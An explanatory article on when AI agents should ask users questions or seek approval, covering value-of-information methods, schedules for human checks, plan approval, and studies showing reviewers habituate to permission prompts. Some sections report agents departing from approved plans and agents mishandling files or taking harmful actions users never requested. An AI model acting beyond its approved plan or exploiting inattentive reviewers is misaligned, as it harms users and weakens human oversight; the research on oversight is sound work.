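When an agent has good reason to pause before a risky action, it still has to choose what to ask. If it asks "Are you sure?" or asks the user to confirm its best guess, a "no" rules out only that guess.

Suppose an assistant finds four flights to Lisbon that fit a user's request. It estimates a 40 percent chance that the user wants the first and a 20 percent chance for each of the others. If it proposes the first flight and the user declines, three equally likely flights remain, so its next guess has a one-in-three chance of being right. Asking for confirmation therefore raises its overall chance of picking the right flight from 40 to 60 percent. Showing all four flights and asking which one the user wants would raise it to 100 percent and take the user a few more seconds.

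### What a question is worth

An agent can calculate a question's value of information before asking it. For a question q with possible answers y,

VoI(q) = Σ P(y)·V(after y) − V(now),

where V is the expected utility of the best available action. The agent subtracts the cost of each question from its value and asks the question with the most left over. If nothing is left over for any question, it acts. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* traces the idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

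Suppose only two flights fit, and the assistant is 70 percent sure that the first is right. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, so acting now is worth 7 on average. A question that settles the matter raises this to 10, a gain of 3. If the right choice is worth only 1, the gain is 0.3. If asking subtracts 0.5, it is worthwhile only in the first case. The assistant is equally confident in both cases, so a fixed confidence threshold would treat them alike.

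Many answers shift the probabilities without settling anything. Here are three questions for the case where the right flight is worth 10:

| Question | Confidence in the first flight after the answer | Expected result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which of these two?" | 100% (seven times in ten) or 0% | 10 | 3 |
| "Is this trip for work?" | 90% (six times in ten) or 40% | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| "Are you checking a bag?" | 80% (half the time) or 60% | 7 | 0 |

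The question about work is useful because one answer would make the assistant switch to the second flight. The assistant would also learn something from the question about the bag, but it would book the first flight whatever the user said, so that question is not useful even if asking it takes no time or effort.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proves for the general case that, leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer can't make the expected outcome worse, because the agent could always ignore it. It also proves that asking adds nothing if the agent would take the same action whatever the answer. The proof assumes that the agent's probabilities for the possible answers are correct.

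A fact can matter a lot to the user and still not be worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a blend of ingredients for a candy maker whose records contain outdated prices. With the old price of glucose syrup, the agent would expect a profit of $3,250, when the best possible profit is $2,800. But the best blend is the same at either price, so asking about glucose syrup can't help. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so the agent should ask about that.

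### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues turned the rule into a procedure that a language model can follow during a conversation:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from the first step gives the chance of each answer.
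4. The program adds each imagined answer to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities again. The program then works out how good the best action would be.
5. The program calculates each question's value minus its cost. If the best question comes out above zero, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

They tested the method on four tasks with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

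| Task | What the agent has to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Identify one of 100 animals | 1 if right |
| Diagnosis | Identify one of 15 diseases, using real conversations between doctors and patients | 10 if right |
| Flights | Predict which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices | Depends on the user's hidden preferences |
| Shopping | Buy a product after the experimenters have removed details from the request | 0 to 1, as scored by GPT-4o |

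The experimenters compared it with four simpler policies. In the first, the model asked no questions. In the second, it asked a fixed number, and in the third, it was told to ask whenever it was unsure. In the fourth, it kept asking until its stated confidence reached a threshold, which the experimenters tuned for each task and cost.

The best-known result combines the first two tasks, using GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question. The method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. The published figures imply that each score adds up ten animal games and one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20. The highest threshold reported for GPT-4.1 was 0.9, and scores were still rising there, so a stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap. Allowing 20 questions every time scored 14.40, slightly more than the method. When each question cost 0.05, the method did clearly better,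 scoring about 9.1 against 8.3 for the best fixed number of questions.

On the flight task, the method scored higher than every policy that asked a fixed number of questions. With a penalty of 0.01, it scored 0.35 and asked about 1.5 questions per user, while the best fixed policies scored 0.32 and asked three or four.

Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They must have counted small shortfalls as matches, because their detailed scores include at least five settings in which a simpler policy did better. Three of those gaps are slight, and the other two came from Gemini when the penalty per question was high. At a penalty of 0.10, the method scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0.

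The stakes changed the agent's behaviour in one pair of games, both with a penalty of 0.05 per question. In the animal game, the agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca with only 55 percent confidence. A 90 percent confidence threshold would have kept it asking until question 17. In the diagnosis game, the same threshold would have stopped it at question nine with the wrong disease, irritable bowel syndrome. The agent continued to question 13, and by then it had changed its diagnosis to constipation.

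### Rewarding agents for informative questions

Information gain is a simpler measure of how much an answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty, whether or not the answer changes the action. By this measure, the question about the checked bag has some value. *Rational Clarification* compared the two measures on ambiguous factual questions, using the same program for both. With GPT-5.4-mini, the versions that tried only to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

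Information gain is still attractive for training, because a developer can calculate it without putting a price on every outcome. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to sit beside a customer-service agent and decide, after each of the agent's actions, whether to ask the user something. Its reward was

[log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] / L,

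where the goal is a written description of what the user really wants and L is its length in tokens. A question earns a reward if the answer makes the true goal look more likely. Staying silent earns zero, so a distracting question is worse than none.

The simulated user in training had to withhold details unless the model asked a specific question. Otherwise, the model could have earned rewards for vague questions.

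Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five different agents. It raised their average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent and asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. More questions helped up to a point, but success fell when the limit on questions was very high.

Better questions could not have fixed most of the failures. When the researchers told one agent at the start everything the user wanted, its success rate rose only from 15.4 to 18 percent. The trained model brought the agent's success rate to 17.8 percent, nearly as high as with full information.

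*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) used separate rewards for what to ask and when to ask. The first was again based on information gain. The second rewarded the model for asking about requests that human annotators had labelled ambiguous, and penalized it for not asking about those requests or for asking about clear ones.

In one example, a user asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covered two years. An untrained model asked for more context, the user rephrased the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

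Removing either reward made the model perform worse. On questions about financial tables, the model trained with both rewards asked for clarification on about 87 percent of ambiguous requests, but this fell to 17 percent when Li and colleagues removed the reward for timing. Without the reward for information, the model still asked on about 76 percent, but its answers after asking were less accurate. The model trained with both rewards also asked for clarification on about 26 percent of clear requests. Because only 16 percent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, roughly three in five of its questions were unnecessary.

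Neither training method accounts for how much harm a mistake would do. A model trained with either method may learn to ask "Which period?" instead of "Could you say more?", but neither method teaches it to ask more readily about a payment than about a calendar entry.

### Whether current models ask about what matters

Tang and colleagues built Ask2Decide, a test of whether agents can tell useful questions from useless ones. Its 43 planning tasks include assigning drivers and scheduling nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, and it can question an "operator" who knows the missing facts but answers only specific questions.

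An optimisation program calculates the value of learning each missing fact. It finds the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, whether the fact is true or false, and uses that loss as the value. Like a value based on averages, this is zero when the same plan is best either way.

Many useful facts are worded much like facts that make no difference, so an agent has to work out how each one would affect the plan. In one task with two vehicles, the first has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best routes, and the second has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't.

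Three of the four models tested asked questions regularly. Before submitting their first plan, they had learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the similar facts that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the three, planned almost perfectly when it was given every fact at the start, but when it had to ask for facts, 58 percent of its first plans were impossible to carry out. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned slightly more of the irrelevant facts than of the useful ones.

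These models chose their questions without explicitly calculating their value. Tang and colleagues suggest using the optimisation program to rank possible questions, but have not tested this.

### What the calculation takes on trust

Dong and colleagues' method uses the same model to produce the probabilities, the imagined answers and the revised probabilities. An overconfident model underestimates the value of a question. An assistant that is 70 percent likely to be right, but estimates 97 percent, would value the question about the two flights at 0.3 instead of 3 and wouldn't ask it. The models were reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diseases.

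The model can also omit a possibility. If it includes only this Friday and next Friday, it will assign no value to asking which airport the user wants.

Estimation errors can also make an agent ask too many questions. The method can always choose to act at once, so with accurate estimates it would do at least as well on average as never asking. Gemini's score of −0.96 at the highest cost therefore suggests that it overestimated how much its questions would help.

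The experimenters also chose the penalty for asking a question, without measuring what users would tolerate. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to the fifteenth question as to the first, which they acknowledge is a simplification. DeepListener, by contrast, let users set how quickly repeated questions annoyed them. The effect of the stated penalty also varied by model. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the number of questions Gemini asked about animals from 8.5 to 4.2, but reduced GPT-4.1's only from 11.8 to 11.5.

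Simulated users are another weak point, because they explain themselves more fully than people do. For Ask2Decide, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, they often just said that it was wrong. Their replies left out the fact the agent needed to correct the plan 43 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary simulated user.

The agent in *Rational Clarification* asks less when it expects the user to correct it afterwards. If users often say only "no, that's wrong", their corrections are worth less than the agent assumes, and asking first is worth more. The paper tested the agent with simulated users and describes trials with real users as an important next step.

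Finally, these methods value each question as if no others could follow it. Suppose eight flights are equally likely and the right one is worth 10. "Is it the 9:40?" and "Morning or afternoon?" both raise the chance of a correct guess from one in eight to two in eight, so each adds 1.25 to the expected result. But if the second question splits the flights evenly, two more like it will identify the right one, while asking about three single flights raises the chance only to one in two. Suppose each question also reduces the result by 1.5. An assistant using these methods would then ask nothing and book a flight at random, for an expected result of 1.25, although three questions that each halved the options would have given 5.5.

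Information gain does better here because it favours the question that splits the flights evenly. Dong and colleagues get some of the same benefit in the diagnosis task by telling the model to propose questions that roughly halve the list of diseases.

The value of learning one fact can also depend on which other facts the agent knows. In the Ask2Decide task with two vehicles, no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. Learning this limit alone doesn't change the best plan, because the best plan from the old records already respects it. Once the agent knows the other missing facts, the limit does change the best plan. An agent that recalculates after every answer can still discover that the limit matters, but only if some other question seems worth asking first.

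## Placing checks in a task of many steps

Horvitz's rule applies to one action at a time, which is not enough when an agent must carry out thirty steps that each build on the last. Suppose every step takes ten seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the user needs ten seconds to check one. If an error wasted only the step it occurred in, the average loss would be half a second per step, so the agent should never stop to ask. But if an error in step 3 spoils everything after it and nobody checks until the end, the agent has to redo 28 steps. The average loss from step 3 is then 14 seconds, so a check seems worthwhile.

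The same calculation gives too many checks, one after each of the first ten steps. A check after step 5 would still catch the error in step 3, and the agent would redo only three steps. The value of each check depends on when the next one comes, so a designer has to plan all the checks together. Checking every step would take the user as long as the task, but an agent that runs unchecked has only a 21 percent chance of getting all thirty steps right.

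### How people look for an agent's mistakes

In *When Should Users Check?*, Jieyu Zhou and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed a way to place checks. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel in New York and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task but only the results of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

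Most of them dealt with errors the same way. They compared the final screenshot with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they skimmed the history, then went through it from the beginning until they found the first error (diagnosis). They told the agent what to do instead (correction) and waited while it redid the task from that step to the end (redo).

The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's log and the screen. In one case the log recorded a click on July 4, but the calendar showed July 9. A user shown only the agent's own account at a check would have missed this.

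The mathematical model leaves out some cases that did not fit the pattern. Choosing a hotel that costs slightly more but has better transport is not clearly an error. One participant who knew the cooking game *Overcooked* well skipped straight to the part that had gone wrong, and some people preferred to fix small errors in the finished file themselves.

### Calculating the best places to check

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Let *c* be the time a check takes, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and *r* the time the agent needs to redo one step. If these times are the same throughout the task, the expected time to finish is

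*T*[*i*,*j*] = *c* + P(no error)·*V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*)·[(*m* − *i*)·*d* + (*j* − *m* + 1)·*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)].

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V*(*x*) is the expected time from step *x* onwards with the best choice of next check, so it is the smallest value of *T*[*x*,*k*] over all later steps *k*. *V*(*x*) is zero once the user has approved the last step.

If the check finds no error, the task continues from step *j*. If the first error is at step *m*, the user inspects the steps up to *m*, the agent redoes everything from *m* to *j*, and the task continues from the last correct step. The formula omits the agent's first run through the task, which takes the same time under any schedule. It also omits the time spent explaining corrections, because the user has to correct each error wherever the checks are placed.

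The program solves this backwards from the last step. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and set *c*, *d* and *r* to one unit of time each. With four steps verified, only step 5 is left. The final check costs 1. There is a 15 percent chance that it reveals an error, which costs one unit to diagnose and one to redo, and then the user is back at the same point:

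*T*[4,5] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *T*[4,5]), so *T*[4,5] = 1.53.

With three steps verified, the agent can run straight to the end or stop for an extra check after step 4. Running to the end gives

*T*[3,5] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + *T*[3,5]) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53), so *T*[3,5] = 2.39.

The 0.1275 is the chance that step 4 succeeds and step 5 fails. Stopping after step 4 gives

*T*[3,4] = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39) = 2.96.

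The extra check takes more time than it saves, so the agent should run to the end. Even when only two steps have been verified, the agent does best to run the remaining three without stopping, at an expected cost of 3.22.

The first two steps are less reliable. The chance that both succeed is only 49 percent, compared with 65 percent for the last three together, so the agent should stop after step 2. Working the formula through for whole schedules gives:

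| When the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 8.96 |
| Only at the end | 9.68 |
| After step 2 and at the end, adjusted after an error | 7.51 |

The adjustment matters if the first check finds that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong. The next check then comes after step 3. (The paper lists the policy as 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 5, which agrees with the formula if the first number is the next step to run.)

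In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step was at most 70 percent reliable. At 99 percent, it had only the final check. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around those four. When checks took longer, the best schedule had fewer of them.

The exact positions of the checks may matter less than how many there are. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that placed checks at random, running each one 5,000 times. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. Every step within a task was equally reliable in these simulations, so there was little to gain from careful placement. A designer who lacks good estimates for each step could probably get most of the benefit by spacing checks evenly.

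### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule by having 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent. The agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 steps or played *Overcooked* in 16 steps. The researchers fixed its speed and errors in advance so that random variation in these would not affect the comparison between schedules. The errors imitated real failures, such as taking a tomato when the recipe needed an onion.

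Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end. Both versions had an error in the same place. A seventh run had no error, so participants would not always expect one.

The calculated checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54 percent. The time fell by 17 percent for shopping, 7 percent for image editing and 16 percent for the game. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

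Nearly all the benefit came from early errors:

| Where the error occurred | Change in time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

The 13.54 percent is therefore an average over the error positions the researchers chose. In real use, the first error is more likely to come early. At the 91 percent reliability assumed for image editing, it is about twice as likely to fall in the first four steps as in the last four, which favours intermediate checks. But the comparison left out runs with no error, which would make up about a third of the total, and in those runs the extra checks only take time.

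Individual checks also became 38 percent quicker, because users had only the latest few steps to consider. The formula uses the same time for every check, however many steps it covers, so it may result in too few checks.

The experiment compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so it can't show whether people would do as well with a check every four steps, or with a pause button. The assumed success rates, between 87.5 and 93 percent per step, came from the researchers' own trials with agents of the time. A more reliable agent would need fewer interruptions on tasks this short, though people might also give it longer tasks.

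### Errors that the agent can't redo

The formula counts only time and treats every error as one the agent can fix by redoing some steps. Suppose step 4 in the five-step example buys a nonrefundable ticket. The formula's best schedule has no check between step 2 and the end, so the user would discover a wrong purchase only after paying for it. A check after step 4 would also be too late, so the user has to see the proposed purchase before the agent makes it.

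Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. A designer can fix those checks first, then use the formula to place the others. In the example, a compulsory check after step 3 raises the expected time from 7.51 to 7.82 units, a small delay for a chance to stop a bad purchase. It also moves the best place for the earlier check from step 2 to step 1.

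Redoing a step also requires a way to return to the state before it. Some coding agents save copies of their working state for this purpose, and these copies are also called checkpoints, although no user looks at them. *RippleCP* (2026) found that the first copy saved 100 seconds, but a second copy one step later saved no time, even though it preserved 41.8 seconds of work. A saved copy can make it easier to recover from an error, but somebody still has to notice the error.

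The formula assumes that users always notice errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A missed error does extra harm under this schedule because the user has marked the faulty step as correct. If the result later looks wrong, the search for the cause will start after the last approved step and miss the faulty one.

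Users may also skip checks. Among the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8 percent reviewed an agent's changes step by step, but one interviewee said they almost gave up on review when a deadline was close.

The formula also leaves out the time spent waiting for a user who is doing something else. Participants in the experiment sat in front of the agent. If a user looks in only every twenty minutes, each check would wait ten minutes on average, while a whole task in the experiment took about four. For that user, the agent should take reversible steps without asking, present them for one review at the end, and stop earlier only before an action it can't undo.

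### Approving a plan in advance

Another way to reduce interruptions is to show the user the whole plan at the start. In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, the user can edit the proposed steps and must accept them before the agent acts. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one. Correcting the plan takes a few seconds and could avoid a second search.

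Reviewing the plan before the agent acts deals with early errors, but only if they are visible in the plan. Early errors were the kind that made intermediate checks worthwhile in the experiment. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the approach with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, an early language model. Participants worked on six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

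Editing helped with one flawed plan, which put the user's two currency transactions into a single step even though the agent could perform only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, but 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit it did. Editing also damaged good plans. The original plan for a task about setting alarms was perfect, and the success rate fell from 95 to 75 percent when people could edit the plan but not supervise the actions.

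A correct plan did not guarantee a correct result either. In one task, a trip to Japan, the plan was right, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 3 to 6 percent of runs when it acted alone, compared with 22 to 23 percent when people could step in. Across all six tasks, a third of the runs with a top-rated plan went wrong. Current models would make fewer of these errors, but a user who reads "choose an itinerary" in a plan still can't tell which one the agent will choose.

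The woman who wants to fly to Lisbon has the same problem. If she approves a plan to find Friday flights, compare fares and buy a ticket, she does so before anyone knows the fare. Her approval can settle the date, the airport and a maximum price, but the purchase still needs its own confirmation unless she is happy to let the agent buy any ticket within those limits. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends both a preview of the plan and a later confirmation whenever the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task.

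### When the plan changes

An approved plan may need to change after the first few steps, for example because a flight is full or a search turns up a better route. In He and colleagues' experiment, users could not change the plan once the agent had started, so those who noticed a missing step after that could not add it.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, argue against such a strict division between planning and acting. Their system for scientific researchers puts the plan in a shared document. The user can run a few steps, look at the results, and then rewrite the remaining steps or take over some of them. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, the system gave users more control than a chat interface and was no harder to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week. Literature research suits this approach because the user wants to read the intermediate results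 anyway, whereas someone who has delegated a grocery order probably doesn't.

Magentic-UI is designed to interrupt the user as little as possible. Users can watch the agent and step in at any time, but they don't have to monitor the plan themselves. After each round of work, a coordinating agent judges whether the plan still fits. If not, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. The weakness is that this relies on a language model to recognise when it needs a new plan, and an agent can depart from the old plan without recognising that.

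Coding agents often depart from the steps they are told to follow. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of an agent that fixed software faults, using four language models. The standard instructions told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, change the code and then test the result, but nothing forced it to do so. With GPT-5 mini, the agent usually skipped reproducing the fault, and with DeepSeek-V3 it often left out steps or did them in the wrong order.

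Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced its departures from the plan and improved the success rate. Following a plan strictly would not always be better, though, because a poor plan produced worse results than no plan. These plans came from developers, but an agent could just as easily depart from one that a user had approved.

Liu and colleagues detected the departures by having software label each action with its phase and compare the sequence with the plan. The comparison covers missing phases, phases in the wrong order and actions that belong to no phase in the plan. They used it to analyse finished runs, but a designer could run a similar comparison during the task and pause the agent when it leaves the approved plan. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes fixing some review points beforehand and having the coordinating software add others if it detects unusual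 behaviour or rising costs.

An agent that pauses at every change to the plan brings back the interruptions the plan was supposed to avoid. If the Lisbon agent searches a second website because the first is down, it can mention this afterwards. If it wants to fly her from a different airport or add a hotel, it should ask before it books, because she has not approved either change.

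## How well people review what they are asked to approve

An approval prompt for a flight to Lisbon prevents a wrong purchase only if the woman reads it and notices the mistake. Both the formula for placing checks and the simplest threshold for acting without asking assume that she always will. Researchers have tested that assumption since the 2000s, at first with browser security warnings, which interrupt people and ask whether to continue, much as an agent's prompts do.

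### Browser warnings

Early laboratory studies suggested that people largely ignored warnings. In one from 2006, 15 of 22 participants clicked through a browser warning without reading it. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to about 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings during everyday browsing. Some warned of sites known for malicious software or for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords. Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not confirm that it had a private connection to the right site.

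| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's SSL warnings. The warnings about malicious software and phishing were almost always right, while many SSL warnings appeared only because a site's owner had misconfigured it. An agent's approval prompts are more like SSL warnings, because most of the actions they describe are harmless.

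Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 82 percent of warnings about the most common SSL error, but only 57 percent of those about expired certificates, and they spent less time on the common one. Nearly half of those who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds. Technical skill did not seem to help. Linux users clicked through 35 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent for Windows users, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing.

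### How repetition dulls attention

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) had people answer the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed its text. Only 14 percent noticed the change at once. In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), showing the pop-up more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

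Those experiments packed many repetitions into a short session. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues instead followed 102 students for three weeks on their own phones. Each weekday the students installed and ranked three apps, and before each installation a message listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told them to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and a quiz at the start checked that they knew the rule. The students saw about five messages a day, and roughly a third listed a forbidden permission.

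At first the students rejected 87 percent of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55 percent, while those whose warning kept changing its appearance still rejected 76 percent. A day or more without warnings restored some of their attention. In a final survey, the students rated the forbidden permissions as far more worrying than the rest, so they had probably not forgotten what to look for. But nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, and some may have decided that the risk was small.

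Habituation can also spread to messages a person has never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman. After each picture, people had to dismiss a routine message about their score, except once, when a security message appeared instead. In one version, the security message was a request for access to the person's location and looked much like the routine message. The published odds imply that about 25 percent of people accepted this request when it came after the first picture, compared with 46 percent when they had already dismissed 14 routine messages.

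Two security messages that looked different from the routine one showed no such increase. People also reacted to an unexpected picture of a duck no faster after 14 messages than at the start, so general tiredness was not the explanation. If an agent uses one design for every prompt, harmless requests can therefore make a user more likely to accept a dangerous one.

### What users of a coding agent approve

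For a long time, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97 percent of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

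An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 percent of the proposed actions were fine. The 39 percent figure for plans doesn't prove that users are good at finding errors either, because rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for a different one before any work starts. The contrast does show that users don't simply accept whatever the agent offers. They may read plans more closely because plans appear less often and describe the work in ordinary language.

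Many users skip some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. About 62 percent had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.

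Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones. Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching works for an edit they can undo, but an interruption may come too late to stop a payment or a deletion.

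The comparison is between newer and older accounts, so the experienced users would not include people who disliked the product and left. Some of the change may also come from people finding the setting they had wanted from the start, because manual approval was the default.

Turning prompts off has contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the user had received a prompt that did not make the effect clear. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often approval works.

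Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reading the finished code can't replace checking the actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

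Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review requests less closely, so the agents that do the most may get the least scrutiny. However, the survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits and did not test whether anything they approved was harmful.

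### The trial with a planted command

An experimenter has to plant dangerous actions to find out how many of them users catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks in a project built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

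Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published figures also give the overlap:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

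The 13.6 percent figure may well not apply to people doing their own work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. In laboratory studies, 55 to 80 percent of participants clicked through Firefox's SSL warnings, but Akhawe and Felt measured 33 percent for a similar warning in ordinary use. In one of those laboratory studies, more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue. Developers who could lose their own work would probably refuse more dangerous commands than the testers did, but nobody has measured how many more.

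Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it published the trial in the announcement that it was making the automated check the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the figures therefore compare different people. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among those who saw the command late. Still, a decline would be expected from the studies of habituation, and even if the 13.6 percent rate tripled, most of the dangerous commands would be approved.

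The trial also tested only one kind of mistake, a destructive command. Recognising one takes technical knowledge, and a program may be able to do it too, but only the woman booking a flight knows which Friday she wants to fly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command. People may be considerably better at catching misunderstandings than the testers were at catching dangerous commands.

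Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came closer to testing this. In the study, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60 percent of those seven, judging by the published totals. They had only 18 prompts to read, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so their task was easier than finding one bad command among dozens of good ones.

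Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to rate the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. These users had something to lose, so the result supports the trial's finding. But they chose their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

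### A threshold for a fallible reviewer

Suppose a reviewer catches a share *h* of the agent's mistakes and approves every correct action. If the agent acts without asking, the average loss is (1 − *p*)·*L*, where *p* is its confidence and *L* the loss from a mistake. If it asks, the loss is (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)·*L* plus the cost of the question, *c*, because the mistakes that the reviewer misses still happen. Asking therefore pays only when

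*h*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*,

and the agent should act without asking when *p* > 1 − *c*/(*hL*). With a possible loss of €500 and a question that costs €0.50, the threshold is 0.999 for a perfect reviewer. It falls to 0.993 for a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of mistakes, and to 0.98 for one who catches 5 percent.

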